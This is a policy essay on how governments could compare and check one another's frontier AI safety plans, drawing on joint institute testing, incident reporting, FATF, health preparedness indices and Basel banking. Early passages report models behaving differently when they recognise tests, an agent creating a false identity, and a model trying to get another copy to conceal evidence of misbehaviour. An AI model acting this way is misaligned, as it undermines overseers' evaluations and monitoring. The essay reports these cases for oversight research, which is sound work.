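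Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities before release. Tests can understate a model's risk if it hides an ability or behaves more carefully than usual, or overstate the risk if it does something harmful because it believes nothing is real. In an international test of AI agents, one agent created a false identity and submitted an application for a US social security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Evaluators can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention it.

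### What institutes found when they tested the same model

For a compatibility review, one government must be able to use another's test results. The International Network has checked how closely its members' results agree. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Two of the tests covered primary-school mathematics and reading comprehension, including questions the passage didn't answer.

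| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after correction | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The institutes' mathematics results first differed by 6.5 percentage points, although they tested the same model on the same questions. They exchanged code and records and found that the gap came from differences in how their software picked out the model's final answer and in how long an answer they allowed. After they corrected for this, the gap was 1.6 points.

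The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic instructions. No team made a mistake, but the American score was closer to the best the model could do, and the other two were closer to what it did with little help. If two governments had both set a threshold of 80%, one relying on the American score would have acted, while one relying on another team's score would not have.

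In February 2025 the Network tested how well models' safeguards worked in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). The languages included French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu.

The Network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests of hacking. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part. The report doesn't name the models or list the US institute as a participant, although the hacking tests used software the institute had written.

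In the tests of fraud and leaks, two models each received 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. They passed a task if they behaved safely, for example by refusing to help a criminal. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Human reviewers decided which attempts passed, and two other AI models judged the same attempts. The AI judges disagreed with the reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges rated the request harmless. An institute that relied on such judges could report a much higher pass rate for the same model than an institute that paid people to read the records.

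Even the people sometimes disagreed, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The institutes also tested each model only once in each language, so Seah and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences.

For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models ten attempts at each task in two sets, varying the settings one at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped. Making the answers more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of task set affected the results far more than any of these settings.

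Of the 79 tasks in the easier set, one model solved 39 in some attempts but not others, and the other model had similarly mixed results on 45. If a model solves a task in three attempts out of ten, an evaluator can report a 30% success rate or that the model can do the task. The second is more useful for judging the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

These exercises suggest that institutes can explain many of the differences between them, and easily remove some, if they share their code and records. Sharing was simple with an open model and public questions, but it would be harder with an unreleased model that one institute had tested under a confidentiality agreement, or with questions about biological weapons that no government wants to send abroad.

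In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to:

- decide what they want to measure, and why, before they start
- score every model's answers by the same rules
- improve their instructions on one set of questions and report results only from another
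- record the version of the model, all settings, and whether its safeguards were on
- run each question several times and report the uncertainty
- read the records for signs that the model cheated or noticed the test

The guidance lets evaluators choose whether to give every model the same instructions. Identical instructions keep the conditions equal, but they may suit one model and hide what another can do. The right choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation, so two institutes can follow the guidance and still get different results. A shared indicator would therefore have to specify whether it measures performance under equal conditions or the best performance evaluators can get from the model.

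The guidance also leaves out much of what the Seoul commitments concern. It covers tests that software can score, mainly tests of what models can do. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to get around safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, or how to interpret results. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members have not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose or how flexible a reporting template should be, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. Reviewers would need answers to both questions before they could rely on reports from several countries.

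### Why more incident reports can be good news

Incident reports cover events outside tests, but their number is also hard to interpret because it depends both on how many incidents happen and on what share of them developers discover and report. Suppose a country has 40 serious incidents in one year and developers report 10 of them. The government then strengthens the law and protects employees who speak up. The next year there are 30 incidents and developers report 24. Reports have risen by 140%, although incidents have fallen by a quarter.

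A reviewer who treated fewer incident reports as better would penalise a government that strengthened its reporting system, and other governments would learn to keep theirs weak. Treating more reports as better would be no improvement, because a country could raise its count by encouraging developers to report trivial faults. Reporting rules also differ, so the same incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can count in the EU but not in California.

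For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because it took the discovery of such behaviour as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring could catch more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes a simple count of incidents impossible to interpret on its own, since either a rise or a fall can be good or bad.

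Reviewers could also ask how the regulator first heard of each incident. Suppose that in the invented country, the regulator learned of 10 further incidents from victims, journalists or foreign governments in the first year, and only 2 in the second. The share of known incidents that it first heard about from someone other than the developer would fall from half to about 8%, which is better evidence that reporting improved. This measure would still leave out the 20 incidents in the first year and the 4 in the second that never came to light.

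### Whether process indicators are enough to begin with

Governments could begin with process indicators, which cover rules and activities but not results, instead of waiting for perfect measurements. Reviewers could ask whether an outside organisation evaluated a model, whether the developer published its thresholds, and whether it has practised shutting a model down. The answers are easier to check than a capability score, and they remain meaningful even when a new model makes last year's test too easy.

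GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much depends on the question. If reviewers asked only whether an outside organisation had evaluated it, the answer would be yes. More specific questions would tell another government more:

| Question | Answer for METR's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Did an outside organisation evaluate the model? | Yes |
| Did it have the final version? | Yes |
| Could it read the model's unedited reasoning? | Yes |
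| Could it publish conclusions based on confidential information without the developer's approval? | No |
| Did it consider its main measurement reliable? | No |

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved its text. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any based on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government that plans to rely on such evaluations should know about these limits before a dangerous model appears, and it can learn about them from a process indicator.

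Process indicators are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Stelling and colleagues point out that their criteria check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well with a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or with an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. It could also raise its score to 54% by copying the strongest passages from its competitors' frameworks, without changing anything its engineers do. Some companies also don't follow their own frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

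Process indicators are a reasonable start when a government needs to know whether information will reach it, who will send it and what the sender may disclose. They can't establish that a model is below a dangerous threshold or that its weights are safe from theft. For those commitments, reviewers should write "not measured" when they have no reliable result, so that nobody mistakes a published procedure for evidence that it works.

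Reviewers could also measure the evaluators by asking every national institute to test the same model each year and publish how far the results differ, as bank supervisors do when they have many banks assess the same portfolio. The institutes would have a reason to take part, because the comparison can reveal errors that none of them would find alone. Singapore learned from such a comparison in 2024 that its mathematics score was more than six points too low.

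## Checking the scores against what happens

A country that scores well on process indicators may still cope badly when something goes wrong. Nobody can say how often that would happen with frontier AI, because the scores are new and there have been few serious incidents. Governments have assessed defences against money laundering, epidemics and bank failures for much longer, and people have compared those assessments with other evidence in all three fields.

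### Good laws and poor results against money laundering

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations, either as members or through nine regional bodies. In a mutual evaluation, experts from several governments examine another country and give it two sets of grades:

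- **Technical compliance** has 40 grades, one for each recommendation. They show whether the country has the required laws and institutions, and run from "compliant" down to "non-compliant".
- **Effectiveness** has 11 grades, one for each result that a working system should produce, such as authorities who understand the country's risks and act on them. They run from "high" to "low".

Technical compliance is a form of readiness. A country can earn a good grade for it by passing a law that makes banks report suspicious payments. To earn a good grade for effectiveness, its officials have to convince the visiting experts that the system catches criminals, for example by showing that the banks' reports lead to convictions and confiscated money. The experts also ask whether those cases match the country's main risks. A long list of small tax cases won't persuade them if most of the country's dirty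 money comes from drug trafficking.

FATF (2022) published results for the 120 countries evaluated between 2013 and the end of 2021, counting the top two grades on each scale as satisfactory.

| Group | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Countries only in regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

In some areas, hardly any country got results. About half had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were effective at it. Only 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively, and 3% did well at getting those businesses to prevent money laundering.

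Part of the overall gap arises because the grades date from different times. A country that improves its laws after an evaluation can receive better compliance grades, which are included in the 76%, but its effectiveness grades stay as they were at the original evaluation. For example, the share of countries with a satisfactory grade on the recommendation about assessing national risks rose from just over 50% to 75% in the follow-up. Some of those countries have probably become more effective too, but their effectiveness has not been regraded.

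The prospect of a site visit also changes what the experts see. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished an assessment of their money-laundering risks within the year before the visit, about a third of those in the last six months. For more than half of the countries, it was their first. The evaluation seems to have prompted governments to assess their risks, but many then had no time to act on what they found. Reviewers of AI plans should likewise expect emergency exercises and new reporting channels to appear just before they arrive. They could ask how each arrangement worked in the year before the government learned of the review.

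An AI review could copy FATF's two grades. For incident reporting, one would cover the law and the other what officials can show they have done with it. FATF has found that many countries still take a "tick box" approach to its standards, and it is giving effectiveness more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025.

The second grade would be much harder to give for frontier AI. Money laundering happens all the time, so a country with no prosecutions is almost certainly missing cases, but an AI regulator with no cases may have had no incidents.

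### What the grey list does

FATF publicly names countries with serious weaknesses. Those on its "grey list" have agreed to fix the problems under closer monitoring, while those on its "black list" have done too little and are not cooperating. A country can come up for review because another member nominates it or because it refuses to take part in evaluations. It can also come up because of poor grades, if it has any of the following:

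- unsatisfactory compliance grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations
- unsatisfactory compliance grades on at least three of six basic recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 results, including at least two that are low
- low effectiveness on at least six of the 11 results

A country with perfect laws could still come up for review if it didn't use them. By early 2022, FATF had named more than 80 countries, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process. This suggests that the pressure leads governments to change their laws, although some might have done so anyway.

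The grey list affects payments through foreign banks, which face closer scrutiny from their own regulators if they deal with a listed country and may decide that the business isn't worth the trouble. The list doesn't formally restrict payments. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 1.3% to 2.6% of its quarterly output. After FATF removes a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost flow returns, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

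These effects are difficult to measure because banks can see a bad evaluation coming and start to withdraw before the listing, and because countries with weak financial laws often have other problems that put investors off. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore also looked at the change right around the publication date, where they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an earlier IMF study (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), also found a large fall in inflows. The older research that Lagarda and Verastegui survey is mixed. One study of 38 tax havens found little effect, while another, using monthly payment records, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments.

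The losses fall mostly on emerging and developing economies and on countries that depend heavily on trade. According to other research in the same survey, grey-listing is linked to cuts in development aid and can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance, which the effectiveness grades were meant to prevent.

None of this shows that grey-listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their findings concern financial flows, not crime. If governments copied the list for frontier AI, they would be copying a penalty for which economists have measured the costs but not the benefits.

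### How states score themselves on health

Under the International Health Regulations, 196 states are legally required to build the capacity to detect and contain disease. Each must score itself every year and send the result to the World Health Organization (WHO). States can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, which WHO introduced in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Outside experts assess the country together with its own specialists and publish a report. These evaluations are intended to take place every four to five years, according to Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*.

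Both methods use five levels and share many indicators, so researchers can compare them directly. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for 93 states that completed both in the same year. It converts each level into 20 points and subtracts the external score from the state's own.

| Period | External evaluations | How much higher states scored themselves |
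|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 52 | 20 points |
| 2018–2020 | 31 | 8 points |
| 2022–2023 | 22 | 6 points |

If the external experts were right, states at first scored themselves a full level too high on average. By 2022–2023, the gap had shrunk to about the equivalent of one level on three indicators out of ten. Over the whole period, the gap was largest for early warning systems, emergency response and infection control in hospitals, where states scored themselves more than 20 points higher than the experts did.

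WHO rewrote both questionnaires during these years so that more of the indicators matched, which explains some of the improvement. States may also have learned what evidence the outside experts accept. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how officials in Sierra Leone meet for two or three days each year, present their evidence for each score and agree on the score in front of all the participants. They fill in the external evaluation's questionnaire at the same time, although no outside team is coming that year.

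The smaller gap doesn't prove that self-assessments have become reliable. Different states took part in each period, and all had volunteered. Bishowkarma and colleagues found no significant difference on 25 of the 28 indicators in the latest period, but with only 22 evaluations they could easily have missed a modest difference. They also work for WHO, which runs both systems. The host country's experts help with the external evaluation, so the gap could have narrowed because the external scores became more generous.

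Governments reviewing AI plans could use the same pairing. Each government would answer the yes-or-no questions about itself, outside reviewers would answer the same questions in the same year, and both sets of answers would appear side by side. Outside reviews are expensive, so most years would have only the government's answers. Readers could decide how much to trust these by checking how closely the government's answers matched the reviewers' in the last outside review.

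### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Two sets of assessors can agree on a score that doesn't predict how a country will perform. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to check scores against outcomes. In October 2019, months before the virus spread around the world, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on preparedness. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* Both countries then had very high death rates from COVID-19.

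Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of the scores in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*. Correlations run from −1 to +1, and a useful preparedness score should have a clearly negative correlation with deaths. Up to July 2020, the correlation with deaths per million people was +0.31 for the index and +0.37 for the external evaluations, so countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to have more deaths per million. The scores also explained little of the difference in how soon countries found their first case, while the number of air passengers arriving from affected Chinese cities explained far more.

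Haider and colleagues also found that a country's death rate rose by about 10% for each extra percentage point of its population aged 65 or over. Rich countries tend to have older populations and higher preparedness scores, so age alone could make preparation look useless or even harmful. Well-prepared countries also test more people and record more of their deaths, which has a similar effect. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded 9%.

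Researchers can correct for poor recording by using excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times. To correct for age, they can divide a country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the same rate as in a reference country:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups (reference death rate × number of people)

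In the invented example below, both countries have 12 million people. The reference death rates are 0.1% for people under 65 and 1.5% for everyone else.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 10 million | 11.5 million |
| People aged 65 or over | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Share of deaths recorded | 90% | 20% |
| Recorded deaths | 18,000 | 3,800 |
| Excess deaths | 20,000 | 19,000 |
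| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 40,000 | 19,000 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The country with the older population did almost five times worse in the recorded figures. The two countries' excess deaths were nearly equal, and after the correction for age, the country with the older population did twice as well.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made both corrections for 183 countries, using the United States as the reference. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. The adjusted correlation would mean that preparedness scores account for a modest but useful share, about 15%, of the differences between countries.

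Whether that figure is right depends on the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, and could not repeat the result with estimates from WHO or The Economist. They point out that those estimates rely more on the deaths that countries reported, which would bring back the problem they were trying to remove. But where a country has no reliable count, the institute has to infer deaths from other facts about the country. If those facts are related to preparedness, the institute's model could create part of the correlation. Christopher Isaac, who co-wrote the study, also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

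Another large study used data from the same institute and reached the opposite conclusion. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, corrected for age and poor reporting in 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for altitude, climate, obesity, smoking and several other factors, while Ledesma and colleagues adjusted only for age and income and looked at total deaths.

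The results also depended on when and where the scores were tested. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the larger EU countries, those with higher scores tended to have higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of +0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 the higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates (−0.55). PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores predicted fewer excess deaths except on islands, perhaps because an island can keep a virus out by closing its borders, regardless of how well prepared it is.

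### What the health scores were measuring

Even if the index predicts deaths, the reasons may have little to do with pandemic preparation. Ledesma and colleagues also calculated the correlation for separate parts of the index.

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
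| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The strongest predictor is a general measure of how well a country is governed, and the estimates in the last two rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on drills, including reviewers of AI plans. A drill can measure how long a warning takes to arrive, but a score for having held one may be of little use.

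Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, reached a similar conclusion from 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Overall, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies had both higher scores and fewer deaths than emerging ones, and within each group the link mostly disappeared. Links are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this doesn't show that preparation was useless, but it does suggest that the index partly measures wealth and competent government. An index of AI safety plans could easily have the same problem, because rich countries with large civil services will have more laws, institutes and published documents whether or not they are ready for a dangerous model.

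Some public health researchers think the critics ask too much of the scores. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that the scores were meant to find gaps, not to predict deaths. In their view, a country needs laboratories and emergency plans, but it also needs leaders who use them and people who trust those leaders. They add that governments can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders.

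That is a fair defence of a checklist, but it makes the checklist very hard to prove wrong, because people can blame any bad result on the leadership. A better test is to compare each indicator with the result it should affect most directly. Ledesma and colleagues (2024) found that countries with a 10% higher score recorded about an 11% higher share of their COVID-19 deaths, after adjusting for income. Recording deaths is one purpose of a health surveillance system, and far fewer other factors affect it than affect the total number of deaths.

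Reviewers could decide in advance what each indicator should predict. For example, a good score for incident reporting should mean that the regulator first hears about most incidents from developers. If regulators in countries with top scores keep learning of incidents from the news, reviewers should change the indicator. They should state this rule before the first results arrive so that nobody can choose a more favorable test later.

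Frontier AI has no equivalent of excess deaths, however. Most rich countries register every death whatever its cause, so statisticians can detect an epidemic even if the health ministry missed it. There is no similar register of stolen passwords or sabotaged software to help researchers find unreported AI incidents. Health researchers also have many smaller outbreaks to learn from. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of disease events from 2010 to 2016, in which a 10% increase in capacity scores was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border events.

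### One portfolio, many answers

Bank regulators found that banks can follow the same rule and still get different numbers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) banks need. The amount depends on how risky a bank's assets are, and large banks may use their own models to calculate some of that risk if their supervisor approves.

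In 2012 the Basel Committee started a programme to check that countries applied its standards consistently. This included comparing the text of national laws, but identical laws would be of little use if banks' calculations differed widely. The programme was also meant to maintain confidence in banks' published figures and to let international banks compete on equal terms (Basel Committee, 2013).

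Published accounts were not enough to tell whether banks calculated risk consistently. If one bank reports half as much risk as another, it may own safer assets or use a model that gives lower estimates. The Committee therefore asked 15 international banks to calculate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios, so that any difference had to come from the calculation. The results varied significantly, and a second exercise later in 2013 confirmed this. The trade publication Investment Executive reports that the banks' modelling choices were an important cause and that the results varied more for more complex investments.

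A simplified, invented rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to three times the loss that its portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Four banks each have an identical €100 million portfolio.

| Bank | Choice | One-in-a-hundred daily loss | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uses prices from the past year, which was calm | €2 million | €6 million |
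| B | Uses four years of prices, including a crash | €4 million | €12 million |
| C | Uses the past year but gives the last few turbulent weeks more weight | €3 million | €9 million |
| D | Makes the same choice as A, but its supervisor demands four times the loss | €2 million | €8 million |

B holds twice as much capital as A for the same risk, though neither has broken the rule. Each choice is defensible, since recent prices may be more relevant but a longer history contains rarer events. When a complex contract's value depends on several prices, a bank also has to decide how those prices move together, so banks' results can differ even more.

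Some differences begin before the calculation, with how a bank classifies its investments. The rules treated investments that a bank meant to trade differently from those it meant to keep, and the bank decided which was which. In its *Fundamental review of the trading book*, the Committee called intent to trade a subjective test that was difficult to police. AI rules often leave similar decisions to the developer, who may be the first to judge whether an incident is "serious" or whether a model used inside the company counts as deployed.

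Assumptions can also distort an average. When banks later estimated how much more capital they would need under new trading rules, the Committee treated three banks as outliers because their assumptions were too cautious, according to *Basel FRTB capital impact study confused by outliers*. One of the three had projected an increase of 531%. If nine banks expect an increase of 40% and a tenth expects 531%, the average is 89%, which is not close to any bank's estimate. Reviewers who collect figures from governments should publish all the answers along with the average.

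The Basel Committee stressed that the hypothetical portfolios showed how much results could vary, not the actual variation for investments that banks owned. Agreement between the banks would not have shown that they were right, either. If all four banks in the example had used prices from the same calm year, they would have given the same answer and been equally unprepared for a crash.

Besides testing the same AI model in several institutes, governments could use this method to compare how regulators judge incidents. Reviewers could send every regulator the same file of invented incidents, describing what an AI agent did in each, when the developer noticed and who was affected. Each regulator would state whether its rules require a report, how serious it considers each incident, and when it would warn other countries. Two governments with identically worded reporting laws might disagree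 about half the cases. As in banking, the file should include difficult cases, because regulators may agree on all the simple ones.

Banks can quickly find out whose predictions were closest, but AI evaluators can't. Each trading day, a bank's model predicts a loss that should be exceeded only one day in a hundred, and by the evening the bank knows how much it made or lost. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed the predicted level two or three times. If they exceed it twelve times, the model is too optimistic, whatever other banks' models show. When two AI institutes disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they can compare their methods, but they have no daily results they can use to check which of them is right.

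## Testing whether the plans fit together

To test whether plans are compatible, reviewers have to read the laws and orders behind the scores and compare their requirements. They can't check compatibility with a sum, as the IMF could with exports and imports, so they have to look for each kind of misfit separately.

### Six ways plans can fail to fit

| Misfit | Test |
|---|---|
| Conflicting duties | Can one company obey both rules at the same time? |
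| Uncovered models or risks | Does at least one plan apply to this model or incident? |
| Different thresholds | Does the same model trigger action in both countries? |
| Late warnings | Does the warning arrive while the other country can still act? |
| Activity moving abroad | Can a company escape the rule by moving and still affect the country that made it? |
| Unsupported assumptions | Has anyone promised what this plan relies on? |

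Many apparent conflicts between duties disappear when a company follows the stricter rule. If one country wants a report within three days and another within fifteen, a company can report to both on day three. That doesn't work when one rule restricts what a company needs to follow another. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads an association of American technology companies, said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

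A model can fall outside every plan even if all countries have one, because each plan may apply from a different model size or to different kinds of harm. Different thresholds are a milder problem, since they matter only when a country that acts on a model needs another country to act too.

To test whether activity will move abroad, reviewers need to know what a company would have to move. Suppose country A requires 90 days of testing before release and country B requires 15. A developer could release its model in B on day 15. If people in A can use the model over the internet, A's longer test does not protect them for the next 75 days. A could close this gap by applying its rule to any model that people in A can use, wherever the developer is based. The developer might then leave A's market. Schruers warned that some services could withdraw from US states where the rules are too hard to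 follow. Companies have an interest in making such predictions, so reviewers should look for cases where a company has left a market or delayed a release.

A national plan can depend on a commitment that nobody has made. In October 2026, Singapore's government said it had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore once it was confident an incident had occurred, but it did not commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. If Singapore's emergency plan assumed a warning within 24 hours, reviewers would have to mark that assumption as unsupported.

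### Comparing pairs, then the whole set

Reviewers can take the tests in this order:

1. List each country's provisions on one subject, such as incident reporting. For each provision, record who must act, which models and incidents it covers, what starts the clock, the deadline, and who receives the information.
2. Compare every pair of countries in both directions, because A may warn B in time while B warns A too late.
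3. Mark each result as a fit, a gap or a conflict.
4. Check all the plans together.

Two provisions fit together if governments can carry out both and each still achieves its purpose. They conflict if one makes the other useless or impossible to obey. There is a gap if one plan needs something that neither country provides. In the opening example, A's 45-day timetable conflicts with B's emergency team. If A had no reporting duty, reviewers would mark a gap instead. The distinction helps because a government has to change an existing rule to end a conflict, but can often fill a gap by adding something.

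Reviewers would have to compare each pair of countries on every subject. Four countries make 6 pairs, but the 24 in the World Internet Conference's assessment would make 276. Reviewers could avoid much of this work by starting with the template's field for assumptions about other countries. If neither country in a pair relies on the other and no company operates in both, their plans are unlikely to clash.

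Plans can be compatible in every pair and still be incompatible as a group. For example, three countries without testing institutes might each plan to send one model a year to the same institute abroad. Suppose each test takes 40 working days and the institute has 100 days to spare. Any two of the countries would need 80 days, which the institute could provide, but all three would need 120.

Waiting can cause a similar failure. Suppose country A will publish its test results only after B does, B only after C, and C only after A. Any two of these plans are compatible, because only one country in the pair is waiting for the other, but with all three plans in effect, no country ever publishes.

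Reviewers can find such problems by adding up the demands on each resource that several countries plan to use, and by drawing an arrow from each government to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, the governments in it are all waiting for each other, and one of them has to act first. Reviewers can also follow a hypothetical AI model and incident through every plan. For 24 countries, this takes 24 readings instead of 276 pairwise comparisons, but one scenario won't reveal every problem, so reviewers would need several.

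### One model under four sets of rules

The reporting rules of the EU, California, New York and China show how this works with real laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The example is therefore set in February 2027 and assumes that none of the rules has changed by then.

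A hypothetical developer has trained a model using 5×10^25 operations, the individual calculations computers perform during training, and sells it in all four places. Under the European Union's *AI Act*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which brings its developer under the strictest rules. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, so the model used five times the European threshold but only half of theirs.

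China's deadlines come from its cybersecurity rules, so a reviewer who searched only for AI laws would miss them. The deadlines don't depend on the size of a model. They have applied since November 2025 to everyone who operates a network in China, including foreign organisations, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

One of the developer's customers is an international hotel chain, which uses the model as an agent to manage bookings. The agent copies guests' personal records to an outside server, including those of 1.2 million Chinese citizens. Nobody is hurt, the losses come to $200 million, and the agent does not deceive its developer. The developer and the hotel chain both discover the breach at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February.

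| | European Union | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 | Developers of models above 10^26 | Operators of networks in China |
| Deadline for the first report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
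| Main recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration; police and sector authorities for critical infrastructure |
| The hotel incident | Report due by 6 February | No report | No report | Report due by 1 p.m. on 1 February |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice sets the EU deadlines. A developer that has signed the Code has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to property. The theft looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report is due on Saturday. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so the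 developer could argue that the breach was not serious. A developer that hasn't signed the Code would still have to report under the Act, but wouldn't have promised to meet these deadlines.

California does not require a report. The model is too small, and the theft is not a kind of incident that the law requires developers to report. The law does encourage them to report incidents with smaller models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve a death or injury, either after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around its controls and makes a catastrophe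 more likely. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, the law would cover the hotel's model but still not the theft, and reviewers who compared only the thresholds would miss that gap.

New York's law leads to the same result because it defines models and incidents the same way. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced an earlier version, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the change could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. Two laws can therefore be highly compatible and still have the same gap.

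In China, the hotel chain has to report the incident, not the developer. A leak of more than a million citizens' data is severe enough to trigger this duty, and the chain has four hours to report it. If the incident counted as "major", the provincial office would have another hour to inform the national office, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025). The chain may know only that somebody copied its files, so it might not name the model in its first report.

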